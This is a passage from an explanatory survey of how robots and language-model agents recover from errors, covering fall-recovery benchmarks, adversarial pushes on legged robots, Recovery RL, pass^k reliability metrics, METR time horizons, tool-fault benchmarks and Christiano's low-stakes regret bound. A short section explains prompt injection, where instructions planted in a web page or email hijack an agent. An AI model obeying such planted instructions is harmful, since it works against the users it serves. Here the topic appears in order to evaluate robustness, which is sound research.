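HoST recovers most often and fastest, but uses more than three times as much energy as ReLoco. The tracker uses the least energy, but gets up only half the time. When every attempt began in a pose from the reference motion, the tracker always got up and still used the least energy, 1.7 kJ compared with 2.3 kJ for ReLoco.

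How well a robot performs before a fall does not reliably predict whether it can get up afterward. Fu and colleagues trained one version of their method on task rewards alone, without examples of human motion. This version followed speed commands more accurately than any other, with an error of 0.07 m/s compared with 0.13 m/s for the full method. But it never got up in 1,250 attempts, while the full method got up in 96.8% of them. They trained each version only once, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

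The recovery rate in tests on the real robot depends on which attempts are counted. The researchers kicked the standing robot 47 times. It kept its balance five times and fell and got up 34 times, and a hardware protection system stopped the other eight tests. The robot therefore recovered from every fall in which the policy kept control. If the eight shutdowns count as failures, the rate is 34 out of 42, or 81%.

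High recovery rates on an open floor are also weak evidence that a robot can recover from harder falls. In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) placed a simulated humanoid beneath a plate that it could lift but not push aside. HoST's recovery rate fell from 98.7% on open floor to 59.8% under the plate, and the rate for HumanUP, another get-up method, fell from 97.6% to 34.4%. Neither method had trained under obstacles, so the test shows the limits of their existing training and doesn't measure how well they could learn to recover there.

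Lu and colleagues trained their own policy under such plates and reached 88.5%. A real robot running the policy stood up in all 20 attempts on open floor and in 95 of 150 under furniture, boards and other objects. The hardest of the seven obstacle scenes was a board with a ladder, where the robot succeeded in 7 of 29 attempts because its arm tended to catch on a rung.

### Attacks on walking controllers

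Engineers can test robots on typical falls or on falls chosen to be as damaging as possible. *SafeFall* (2025) uses typical falls. It identified six causes of falls on real hardware, such as sensor drift and slipping feet, and found that most falls involved several at once. It then simulated 81,920 runs, combining up to three causes in each according to how often they had occurred together.

Only a few studies have tried to generate failure cases for legged robots, according to *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025). In one of the most detailed, *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues trained adversaries to make the legged robot ANYmal fall.

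Shi and colleagues began with a simple controller for a simulated robot on flat ground and limited the pushes to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction. Four standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. An adversary that chose each push according to the robot's movements made it fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to make the robot fall using joysticks, and three succeeded.

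They then attacked a much stronger controller, which had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves. The adversary could falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3° and alter its speed commands by up to 0.5 m/s. These changes made the robot lose its balance on flat ground, in simulation and in reality. When the orientation errors stayed within 2°, it remained upright. Orientation errors of this size are realistic, since the robot's estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3° during ordinary indoor walking.

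In simulation, the adversary could also push on the robot's feet with up to 15 newtons of force. Any two of the three kinds of disturbance together could make the robot fall, but none could alone, so testing one at a time would have missed the weakness.

The worst event, such as a fall, does not always produce the lowest return. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary for lowering the controller's reward, it made the robot walk badly but not fall, because bad walking brought continuing penalties while a fall ended the run with a reward of zero. They had to reward the adversary for falls directly. An engineer who defines the worst case by return therefore needs to check that the reward function gives a fall a lower return than bad walking.

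To repair the controller, the researchers exposed it to the adversary in 5% of its training. New adversaries then failed to make it fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. Its average speed error changed by less than 0.01 m/s on each of four terrains, so the added robustness had almost no effect on nominal performance. The failed attacks are still weak evidence about the worst case, because in the simpler test, a controller that had learned to withstand pushes towards one side fell again when a new adversary pushed it towards the other.

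All these attacks ended when the robot fell or was about to fall, so they do not measure recovery. A worst-case test of recovery would let the adversary continue past that point and reward it for leaving the robot in a position it cannot get up from.

### Handing over before the error

A robot can also try to turn back before an error happens. In *Recovery RL* (2020), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues split the agent into a task policy, which pursues the reward, and a recovery policy, which tries only to stay safe. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of breaking a safety constraint, such as hitting an obstacle:

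$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t}\, c_t\Big]$$

Here c is 1 when the agent breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, and the episode ends at the first violation. Without the discount, the sum would be the probability of ever breaking the constraint. Each step works as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The safety critic estimates the risk of taking it.
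3. If the risk is at most a threshold ε, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses a different one.

The critic and the recovery policy start learning from recorded examples of violations, so the robot does not have to cause them all. During training, the program stores the outcome of each step with the action that the task policy proposed, even if the recovery policy replaced that action. This teaches the task policy what happens when it proposes a dangerous action. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed its task.

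The threshold limits the estimated probability of a violation, so it does not provide a worst-case guarantee. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that setting ε to zero and removing the discount would produce a worst-case problem, but that this requirement may be hard to satisfy when the dynamics are unknown. The protection also depends on the critic estimating risk accurately and on the recovery policy being able to reduce it. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened, so either the handover came too late or the recovery policy failed.

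The Recovery RL paper compares methods by the ratio of successes to violations over all of training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and about three times as high on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. The ratio alone is an odd measure of safety. The paper adds 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so a robot that never moves scores 1, while one with 100 successes and 200 violations scores about 0.5. The separate counts support the paper's conclusion better. In a task where a robot arm had to remove a block without toppling others, the best version of Recovery RL had both the most successes and the fewest violations.

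### RoboRecover

After a robot arm knocks over a cup or grips it badly, it has to work out what has changed before it can continue. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,000 such situations, split evenly between the simulators RoboTwin and LIBERO. In each simulator, 800 are for training and 200 for testing.

The situations come mainly from runs in which a policy failed. For LIBERO, Li and colleagues also randomly disturbed policies' actions and had people steer the arm into trouble. Three annotators looked for the point where each run went wrong and did not recover. To recreate that point, the simulator resets the scene and replays the recorded actions that led to it. The tested policy then takes over with the original instruction and the full step limit. Li and colleagues kept a situation only if the replay put the gripper and the objects within 2 mm of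 their positions in the original run.

Li and colleagues tested six policies in each simulator. The table gives the results for LIBERO, and its last column shows the lowest recovery rate among nine groups defined by the stage of the task and the kind of error.

| Policy | Success from normal starts | Recovery rate | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% | 50.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% | 21.8% |
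| Cosmos Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% | 36.7% |
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% | 27.9% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% | 24.3% |
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% | 12.1% |

UnifoLM was the best policy from normal starts but recovered from errors less than half the time. π0.5 ranked fourth from normal starts but had the highest average recovery rate, and also the highest rate in its weakest group of situations. Fast-WAM was second on average, while Cosmos Policy was second when policies are ranked by their weakest group. The weakest-group ranking is less reliable because some groups contain only about ten situations.

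These results mainly concern policies that learned largely by imitation, rather than by reinforcement learning. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually fine-tune policies that turn images and instructions into robot actions, such as π0.5, on demonstrations of the task. If the demonstrations go smoothly, they contain few examples of how to recover, which may explain part of the gap. An agent that learns by trial and error encounters its own mistakes during training, although ReLoco's task-only version shows that this is not always enough.

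The recovery rates also depend on how Li and colleagues selected the situations. They had four policies attempt each situation five times and kept only those with 2 to 18 successes in the 20 attempts. If robots always recovered from 80 of 100 errors, half the time from 10 and never from the other 10, their true recovery rate would be 85%. The benchmark would report about 50%, because only the 10 errors they recover from half the time would pass the filter. If they instead always recovered from 10 errors, half the time from 10 and never from 80, their true rate would be 15%, but the benchmark would still report about 50%.

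The 64.40% therefore does not estimate how often π0.5 recovers from errors in use. The drop from 94.17% is not a like-for-like comparison either, because Li and colleagues did not filter the normal starts in this way. The annotators also left out errors that the original policy later corrected, which removes many easy cases. The filter removes the states from which the policies almost never recover, which a worst-case test would need to include. The rates are more useful for comparing policies, but Li and colleagues used four of the six tested policies to set the filter, which may help or hurt the other two.

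Different policies failed in different situations. In RoboTwin, policies recovered from 15% to 20% of the situations produced by their own failures, while the best other policy recovered from 58% to 70% of the same situations. Some of this gap is expected, because the situations come from runs in which the original policy failed. Choosing the best policy for each LIBERO situation after seeing the results would raise the recovery rate to 91.8%.

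Li and colleagues used these differences to develop two remedies for π0.5. Reversion returns the robot to its state 30 steps before the point where the run went wrong. Correction leaves the robot where it is and gives control to a second network for 30 steps. That network learned from cases in which another policy recovered and π0.5 usually did not. Either remedy can start at once or wait for a monitor, a model that predicts from the camera images whether the run has gone wrong.

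| Method | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 64.4% |
| Reversion | 74.0% |
| Reversion with monitor | 77.0% |
| Correction | 71.2% |
| Correction with monitor | 75.5% |

Reversion works better in these tests, but it benefits from a simulator that can restore an earlier state exactly. A real arm can move back to an earlier position, but it can't put a spilled drink back in its glass. Correction starts from the damaged state, so its improvement is more likely to carry over to real robots.

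### Which measures reward avoiding errors

A recovery rate covers only runs in which something has gone wrong, so a robot gets no credit for avoiding errors. If a share e of tasks involve an error and the robot recovers from a share ρ of those, its overall success rate is

$$\text{success} = (1 - e) + e\rho$$

provided that it completes every task without an error. A robot that errs in 80 of 100 tasks and recovers in 60 has a recovery rate of 75% and completes 80 tasks. One that errs in 10 tasks and recovers in 5 has a recovery rate of only 50%, but it completes 95.

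Some measures make this problem worse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists a metric called multi-step task resilience, which divides the number of tasks with a successful recovery by the total number of multi-step tasks. The careless robot above scores 60%, the careful one scores 5%, and a robot that never made a mistake would score zero.

In August 2026, *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) proposed three further measures and applied them to ten methods for controlling household robots with language models, on 400 simulated tasks:

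- **Recovery cost** adds up the extra planning, extra movement and lost progress between the moment a robot leaves its normal course and the moment it returns. It then divides the total by the work that remained.
- **Stability β** is the largest change in how erratically the robot behaves, relative to the size of the disturbance that caused it. Lower is better.
- **Stress capacity λ\*** is the highest level of stress, from 0 to 1, at which the robot still meets a combined standard for progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety.

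Recovery cost reflects little or none of a robot's ability to avoid errors, because the program calculates it only when it detects that the robot has left the normal course and returned. If the average leaves out runs without errors, a robot that learns to avoid errors with low recovery costs will appear to get worse. The measure may also miss failures from which the robot never returns. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost of the ten methods, 6.5, but completed only 38.5% of its tasks. Reflexion completed 56.3% with a recovery cost of 57.3. Comparing recovery costs is more informative when methods have similar success rates. CoPAL, for example, completed 55.8% of its tasks, close to Reflexion's rate, with a recovery cost of 11.9.

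Stability β is a worst-case measure because it takes the largest change over all the disturbances considered. It measures consistency, so a robot that fails in the same way every time still gets a perfect score. As in other worst-case searches, testing gives only a lower bound on β.

Stress capacity comes closest to rewarding a robot for avoiding errors, because a robot that makes fewer of them keeps more of its progress as conditions get harder. It also uses the poorer results at each stress level instead of the mean. But the formula averages several ratios, so a good result on one can offset an unacceptable result on another, even if that other is safety. It also uses the highest stress level at which the robot meets the standard, even if the robot fails at a lower level.

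Improving either recovery cost or task completion can worsen the other. A change to a robot's planner meant to reduce recovery cost lowered it from 59.1 to 33.7, but task completion also fell, from 0.887 to 0.819. Another change, meant to help under high stress, raised completion from 0.833 to 0.917 but nearly tripled the recovery cost.

The ordinary return, measured from normal starts, rises both when a robot avoids errors and when it recovers from them. For the walking robot at p = 0.10 and q = 0.5, halving the chance of a fall raises the return from 33.9 to 36.7. Doubling the chance of getting up, so that the robot always rises after one step, raises it to 36.5. The return alone cannot show which improvement the engineers have made. To tell, they need the error rate and the recovery rate, both of which should be measured in conditions that resemble the robot's actual work.

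## Language-model agents when their tools fail

A language model is a neural network that writes text one fragment at a time. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the requests it writes to tools, such as a flight-booking system. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation before writing its next request. This continues until the model writes that the task is finished or reaches a limit on steps. The agent can often recover from an error, but it first has to detect it.

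Developers first train the model to predict text, then train it further, partly with reinforcement learning that rewards runs ending in a correct result. The model is the policy, and each message or tool request is an action. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) treats customer-service tasks as partially observable MDPs. The agent never sees the full state, which can include the entire booking database, and has to infer it from tool results and the customer's messages.

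Defining a worst case requires an uncertainty set, and researchers have not agreed on one for language-model agents. Attacks on Atari agents could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, but text has no comparable limit, because adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning while a complete rewording may preserve it. A set containing every possible tool response would not help either, because it would include impossible tasks, like the van's when its roads are closed. Each research group therefore chooses its own short list of disturbances.

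Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply to open-ended work, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Most of the evidence on reliability therefore comes from tasks with a checkable result.

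### Eight tries at the same task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. The agent works for a shop or an airline, with a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer and reveals the request bit by bit. A run scores 1 if the final database matches the only correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything required, and 0 otherwise. The score can miss some policy violations, such as issuing a correct refund without asking for confirmation.

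The customer's wording varies between runs, so an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent tries at a task, averaged over tasks. If p is its success rate on a task,

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\big[p^k\big]$$

Pass^8 is the chance that eight customers who make the same request all get the right result. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, which matters when a program can test several answers and keep a good one.

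Two agents can have the same 90% average success rate even if one succeeds 90% of the time on every task and the other always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Average | pass^8 | pass@8 | Success rate on the worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 43% | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |

B scores higher on pass^8, but A scores higher on the worst-case criterion applied to tasks. Pass^k therefore measures consistency and does not replace a worst-case measure. As k grows, it approaches the share of tasks that the agent never fails, however badly the agent does on the rest. The agents also need different remedies. Retrying a task helps A if something can detect the first failure. It never helps B, so B's developers have to find out which tasks it cannot do.

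To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes c. The estimate is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With six successes in eight runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. Squaring 6/8 gives 56%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because the measured success rate is uncertain.

GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, solved about 61% of the shop tasks on average, and its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. It must have solved some tasks almost every time and others much less reliably.

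*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the average success rate to separate consistency from quality. For k = 8, agent A scores 0.48 and agent B scores 1. An agent that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and always fails the rest also scores 1, so the ratio means little without the average.

Faulty tasks distort all these measures. *J-tau* (2026) reports that τ-bench still contained some tasks that nobody could solve and others with more than one acceptable result. An unsolvable task makes a reliable agent look like agent B, and an ambiguous one can make it look like agent A.

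Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of errors of this sort. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of the remaining 26 tasks and on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark. They measured consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. This is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails on each task and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 0.64 and agent B would score 1.

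Accuracy rose greatly over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Consistency stayed low in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models also did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues left safety violations out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

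### One error in a hundred steps

The success rate on a whole task depends on what happens at each step. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps, the errors are independent, and any error that it does not repair ruins the task. If it repairs a share ρ of its errors, its success rate over n steps is

$$\big(1 - 0.01\,(1-\rho)\big)^n$$

An agent that repairs none of its errors completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it completes 90%, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. These repairs also increase the longest task it completes half the time from 69 steps to 693.

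An agent can repair only the errors it notices. If it notices half of them and repairs 90% of those, ρ is 0.45 and the success rate over 100 steps is 58%. The calculation also assumes that repairs take no extra steps and do no damage.

An agent's success rate depends on how errors are distributed across tasks as well as on the average error rate per step. If every task has an error rate of 1% per step, an agent that repairs nothing completes 37% of 100-step tasks. If half of the tasks instead have an error rate of 2% and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but the agent completes 57% because the errors fall on fewer tasks. In the harder half, it completes only 13%.

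### How long a task an agent can finish

METR describes ability by the length of task that a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time that human experts need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of a task, since the model itself often works several times faster than a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers time experts on software tasks, usually run the model six times on each, and fit a curve for its success rate p at length t:

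$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives 80% success.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post, quotes METR's 80% horizon for the model as 25 minutes. These two points give a β of about 0.81 and determine the rest of the curve.

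| Required success rate | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | 30 seconds (extrapolated) |

Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% therefore limits the agent to tasks less than a fifth as long. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A small increase in the required success rate could therefore shorten the horizon from half an hour to a couple of minutes, which also makes the extrapolated figures rough.

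GPT-5's measured 80% horizon is 25 minutes, but it would be 44 minutes if the model had a constant chance of failing per minute of human work. The gap suggests that tasks differ in more than length, and METR's results for individual tasks support this. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its average was 50% and its pass^8 was about 33%, whereas an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would have a pass^8 of 0.4%. Six successful runs do not prove perfect reliability, though, since an agent with a 90% success rate passes all six 53% of the time.

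Horizons have since grown considerably, but the individual estimates are uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the model abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the speed at which they double changed by less than 10% in every variation.

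The kind of work matters even more than the required success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal work data and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, but METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check.

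### Broken tools

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery directly with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks that each require a chain of tool calls. In a quarter of the tasks the agent has no alternative tools, and in the others it can replace one or more steps with different tools. The benchmark runs every task once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, which it triggers when the agent reaches a chosen point in the chain.

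The agents worked under two sets of instructions. The standard set did not mention faults, while the other warned that tools might fail and explained what to do. The table gives the average recovery rate of nine models after the warning.

| Fault | Example | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error message, first call only | "Service Temporarily Unavailable" | 81% |
| Error message, every call | "Tool Not Found" | 38% |
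| Wrong data, first call only | A negative price | 28% |
| Wrong data, every call | Weather for the wrong city | 18% |

The agents usually tried again after a temporary error message. They did much worse when the tool returned an absurd value in the right format, because they often accepted it and passed it on to the next tool. This is the unnoticed error in the previous calculation, and a high repair rate for visible errors does not prevent it.

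Rabanser and colleagues found most models close to the maximum score for tool faults, but the faults were mainly ones that an agent can see, such as a failed login or a malformed call, so the result is little evidence about silent errors. Their program caused failures at random with a probability of 20%. If a retry has an independent 80% chance of working, three tries all fail less than 1% of the time, so the high scores fit the 81% in the first row.

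Zhu and colleagues report three measures. Task success is the share of runs that end correctly. Recovery rate, as for robots, covers only runs that met the fault. It is the share of those runs in which the agent retried, found another route, or stopped when no route existed. Recovery cost is 1 − c\*/c for a successful run, where c is the number of tool calls made after the fault and c\* is the smallest number possible. It is 1 for a failed run. A successful agent that needed four calls and made eight therefore has a recovery cost of 50%. The next table shows averages over all four faults, and its last two columns are for agents that had the warning.

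| Model | Success, no fault | Success with faults, no warning | Success with faults, warning | Recovery rate | Recovery cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 26% | 46% | 57% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 22% | 42% | 47% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 31% | 41% | 47% | 58% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 27% | 34% | 37% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 17% | 22% | 35% | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57% | 19% | 22% | 27% | 73% |

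GPT-5.5, which ranked second on the paper's combined score, completed 70% of tasks when there were no faults, 31% with faults, and 44% with faults after the warning. All these models date from the first half of 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

As with the robot arms, success in normal conditions did not predict recovery. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best model when no tools failed, but when tools failed without a warning, it did worse than four of the other models compared. When a tool returned wrong data once, the warning raised Gemini's success rate from 7% to 43%. Gemini could evidently recognise many of the absurd values but did not look for them unless told to.

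Some of the low scores without a warning are due to the standard instructions, which told agents to complete every part of the task and did not mention stopping. If a tool fails permanently and the task has no alternative route, the agent should stop and report the problem. After a permanent error message in such tasks, the nine models stopped correctly in only 1% to 9% of runs. With the warning, which tells them to stop, Gemini did so in 60% of runs and Claude in 21%.

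Recovery cost is hard to compare between models because a run that never reaches the fault counts as zero. An agent that fails early can therefore look efficient. Qwen3.5-397B has a lower recovery cost than Claude, although it completes about half as many tasks. On one group of 100 tasks, a smaller Qwen model failed 62 runs but had an average recovery cost of only 24%, so at least 38 of those failures must have happened without the agent reaching the fault.

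Which model is most robust depends on whether the criterion is worst-case or average performance. With the warning, Claude completed 75.5% of tasks after a single error message, compared with 65.3% for Gemini. On permanent wrong data, the hardest of the four faults for both models, Gemini completed 34.0% and Claude 25.3%, so Gemini has the better worst case. If these were the only two faults, Claude would have the higher average whenever single error messages made up more than 46% of them. The averages in the table give every fault equal weight, but a company's own tools are unlikely to fail in those proportions.

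Zhu and colleagues also compared six models whose sizes are public. For each tenfold increase in size, the success rate without faults rose by 17.9 percentage points and the recovery rate by 4.9 points. They conclude that recovery is a separate skill that may need its own training. However, the sample is small, and the models come from different developers and differ in more than size.

### A proposed law of recovery

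Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose that a simple score predicts how much an agent loses through imperfect recovery. They define expected recovery regret as the difference in expected loss between a policy π and the best possible recovery policy π\* under the same random faults:

$$\text{ERR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\pi) - L(\pi^*)\big]$$

The loss L is an average-case measure, calculated as a discounted sum over steps. Each step adds 1 if it ends in an unresolved tool failure, plus a smaller amount for the text the agent had to process.

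Nobody knows the best possible policy, so the authors look for a substitute that testers can observe. Their efficiency score divides the share of successful runs, RR, by a penalty for the average cost C, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\text{RR}}{1 + \lambda C} \qquad\qquad \text{ERR} \approx \frac{1 - \text{ES}}{1-\gamma}$$

The second equation is the law, which predicts regret. With the paper's values of λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs at a cost of 0.2 has an efficiency score of 0.73 and a predicted regret of 2.7. The law assumes that costs are bounded and vary little, and that the pattern of faults does not change over time.

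Vuddanti and Chittiprolu tested five recovery methods on four benchmarks, with 200 runs for each combination of model, method and benchmark.

| Method | Efficiency score | Predicted regret | Observed regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 0.312 | 6.88 | 7.17 |
| ToolBench | 0.504 | 4.96 | 5.02 |
| ToolReflect | 0.577 | 4.23 | 4.31 |
| CRITIC | 0.661 | 3.39 | 3.45 |
| FORTIFY | 0.814 | 1.86 | 1.87 |

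The predictions are within 5% of the observations, but the last column conflicts with the paper's own definition of regret. The authors say they measured regret against the best policy they tested, because the true optimum is unknown. That policy's regret must therefore be zero, yet the lowest figure in the table is 1.87. If FORTIFY is the best policy and the other figures are measured from it, CRITIC's regret is 1.58, less than half the prediction. The law would still fit the differences between methods fairly well, but not the absolute values.

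The derivation is also weaker than the word "law" suggests. It assumes that the expected loss per step is proportional to 1 − ES, and summing this loss over discounted steps gives the law almost immediately. The constant of proportionality should come from the theory or from a separate measurement, but it is instead absorbed into the definition of the score.

The derivation also treats the share of successful runs as the share of successful steps, but the two can differ greatly. The agent with a 1% error rate succeeds on 99% of its steps but, without repairs, completes only 37% of 100-step tasks. If we leave out costs and count each error once, its discounted loss is about 0.1, while the law predicts a regret of 6.3. The approximation can work only where the two shares are close, as they may be in short tasks.

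Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge some of these limits. They write that the shared reference policy could explain part of the close fit, and that they have not repeated the test with a stronger or weaker one. They checked the linear approximation only through the final averages, and only on models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than leading models. When they made costs vary more, the prediction failed. The efficiency score may still be convenient for ranking recovery methods, although two other formulas they tried ranked the five methods in the same order.

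### Hostile inputs

The faults in ToolMaze do not depend on the agent's weaknesses, but an attacker can choose what a tool returns, for example by placing instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Researchers call this prompt injection. Rabanser and colleagues exclude attacks from their tests, and Zhu and colleagues leave them to future work, so a good score in either study is not evidence of security. The silent errors give some reason for concern, since an agent that accepts a negative price without checking it may also trust a hostile message too readily.

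Testers usually measure resistance to such attacks by their success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. This rate is an average over the attacks they tried, and the risk it implies depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at least once 63% of the time. At 0.1% per attempt, the figure is still almost 10%.

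Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a message that works can send it to every copy of the same agent, just as the Go expert could repeat the circling attack against one program after another. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness, like KataGo's perfect record against old opponents. The evidence is stronger when testers can adapt their attacks to the agent's defences and report how many attempts they made as well as how many succeeded.

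## Mistakes that can and cannot be undone

Good average performance is much more reassuring when an agent's mistakes can be undone than when they cannot. If an agent books the wrong flight, it can usually cancel the booking, and its developers can retrain it to make that mistake less often. But an agent that deletes a company's only copy of its records cannot make up for the loss by working well afterwards.

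In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which good average performance is enough. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He wanted to study how to choose a good training objective separately from how to prevent rare disasters.

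### The low-stakes bound

Suppose that an AI system makes a series of decisions. Let U_t(y) be the expected total value if the system outputs y at decision t and an aligned model, one that does what people want, makes every later decision. The setting has three parameters:

- ρ is the most that one decision can change this value, or the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′).
- k is the delay before retraining. When the system makes decision t + k, its developers have already trained it on everything up to decision t.
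- T is the number of decisions.

The goal is a total shortfall, compared with an aligned model that makes every decision, of at most the order of

$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}$$

This shortfall is a cumulative regret, with the aligned model as the reference policy. The regret per decision is ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Christiano's argument starts by dividing the shortfall among the decisions. Suppose that an aligned model would achieve a value of 100 over three decisions. The system's first output costs 2, even if an aligned model takes over immediately afterwards. Its second output is as good as the aligned one, and its third costs 5. The final value is 93, and the shortfall of 7 is the sum of the three separate losses. In general, if y\*_t is the aligned model's output and y_t is the system's,

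$$U_1(y^*_1) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\,\big]$$

The two sides are equal because U_t(y_t) is the same as U_{t+1}(y\*_{t+1}). In both, the system has made the first t decisions and an aligned model makes the rest. The sum therefore telescopes, with all the intermediate terms cancelling. Each loss is at most ρ and already includes the decision's later consequences.

The next step is online training, in which developers adjust the model a little after every decision. If the loss is convex, a standard result limits the cumulative regret to

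$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta\, G^2\, T}{2}$$

Here η is the size of each adjustment, D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best fixed ones, and G is the steepest slope of the loss. Small adjustments make the model learn slowly, which increases the first term, while large ones make it respond too strongly to its latest decision, which increases the second. The best compromise is η = D/(G√T), which gives a regret of DG√T. Since G is proportional to ρ, the regret is of order ρ√T.

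This result holds for any sequence of inputs, even one an adversary chooses, so developers do not have to assume that future decisions will resemble past ones. The guarantee is worst-case over the inputs but average-case over time, so it allows the system to do badly for a while after every change in its circumstances, provided that retraining eventually catches up.

Christiano works through the case k = 1 and expects longer delays to be much the same. With a convex loss, developers can do better than his goal requires by simply running k copies of the model in turn, so that each copy gets feedback on its last decision before making another. Each copy makes T/k decisions, so the total regret is of order k · ρ√(T/k), or ρ√(kT).

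### Neural networks break the convexity assumption

A loss is convex if the line segment joining any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Gradient training on a convex loss cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global minimum. Neural network losses are not convex, so the proof does not cover them.

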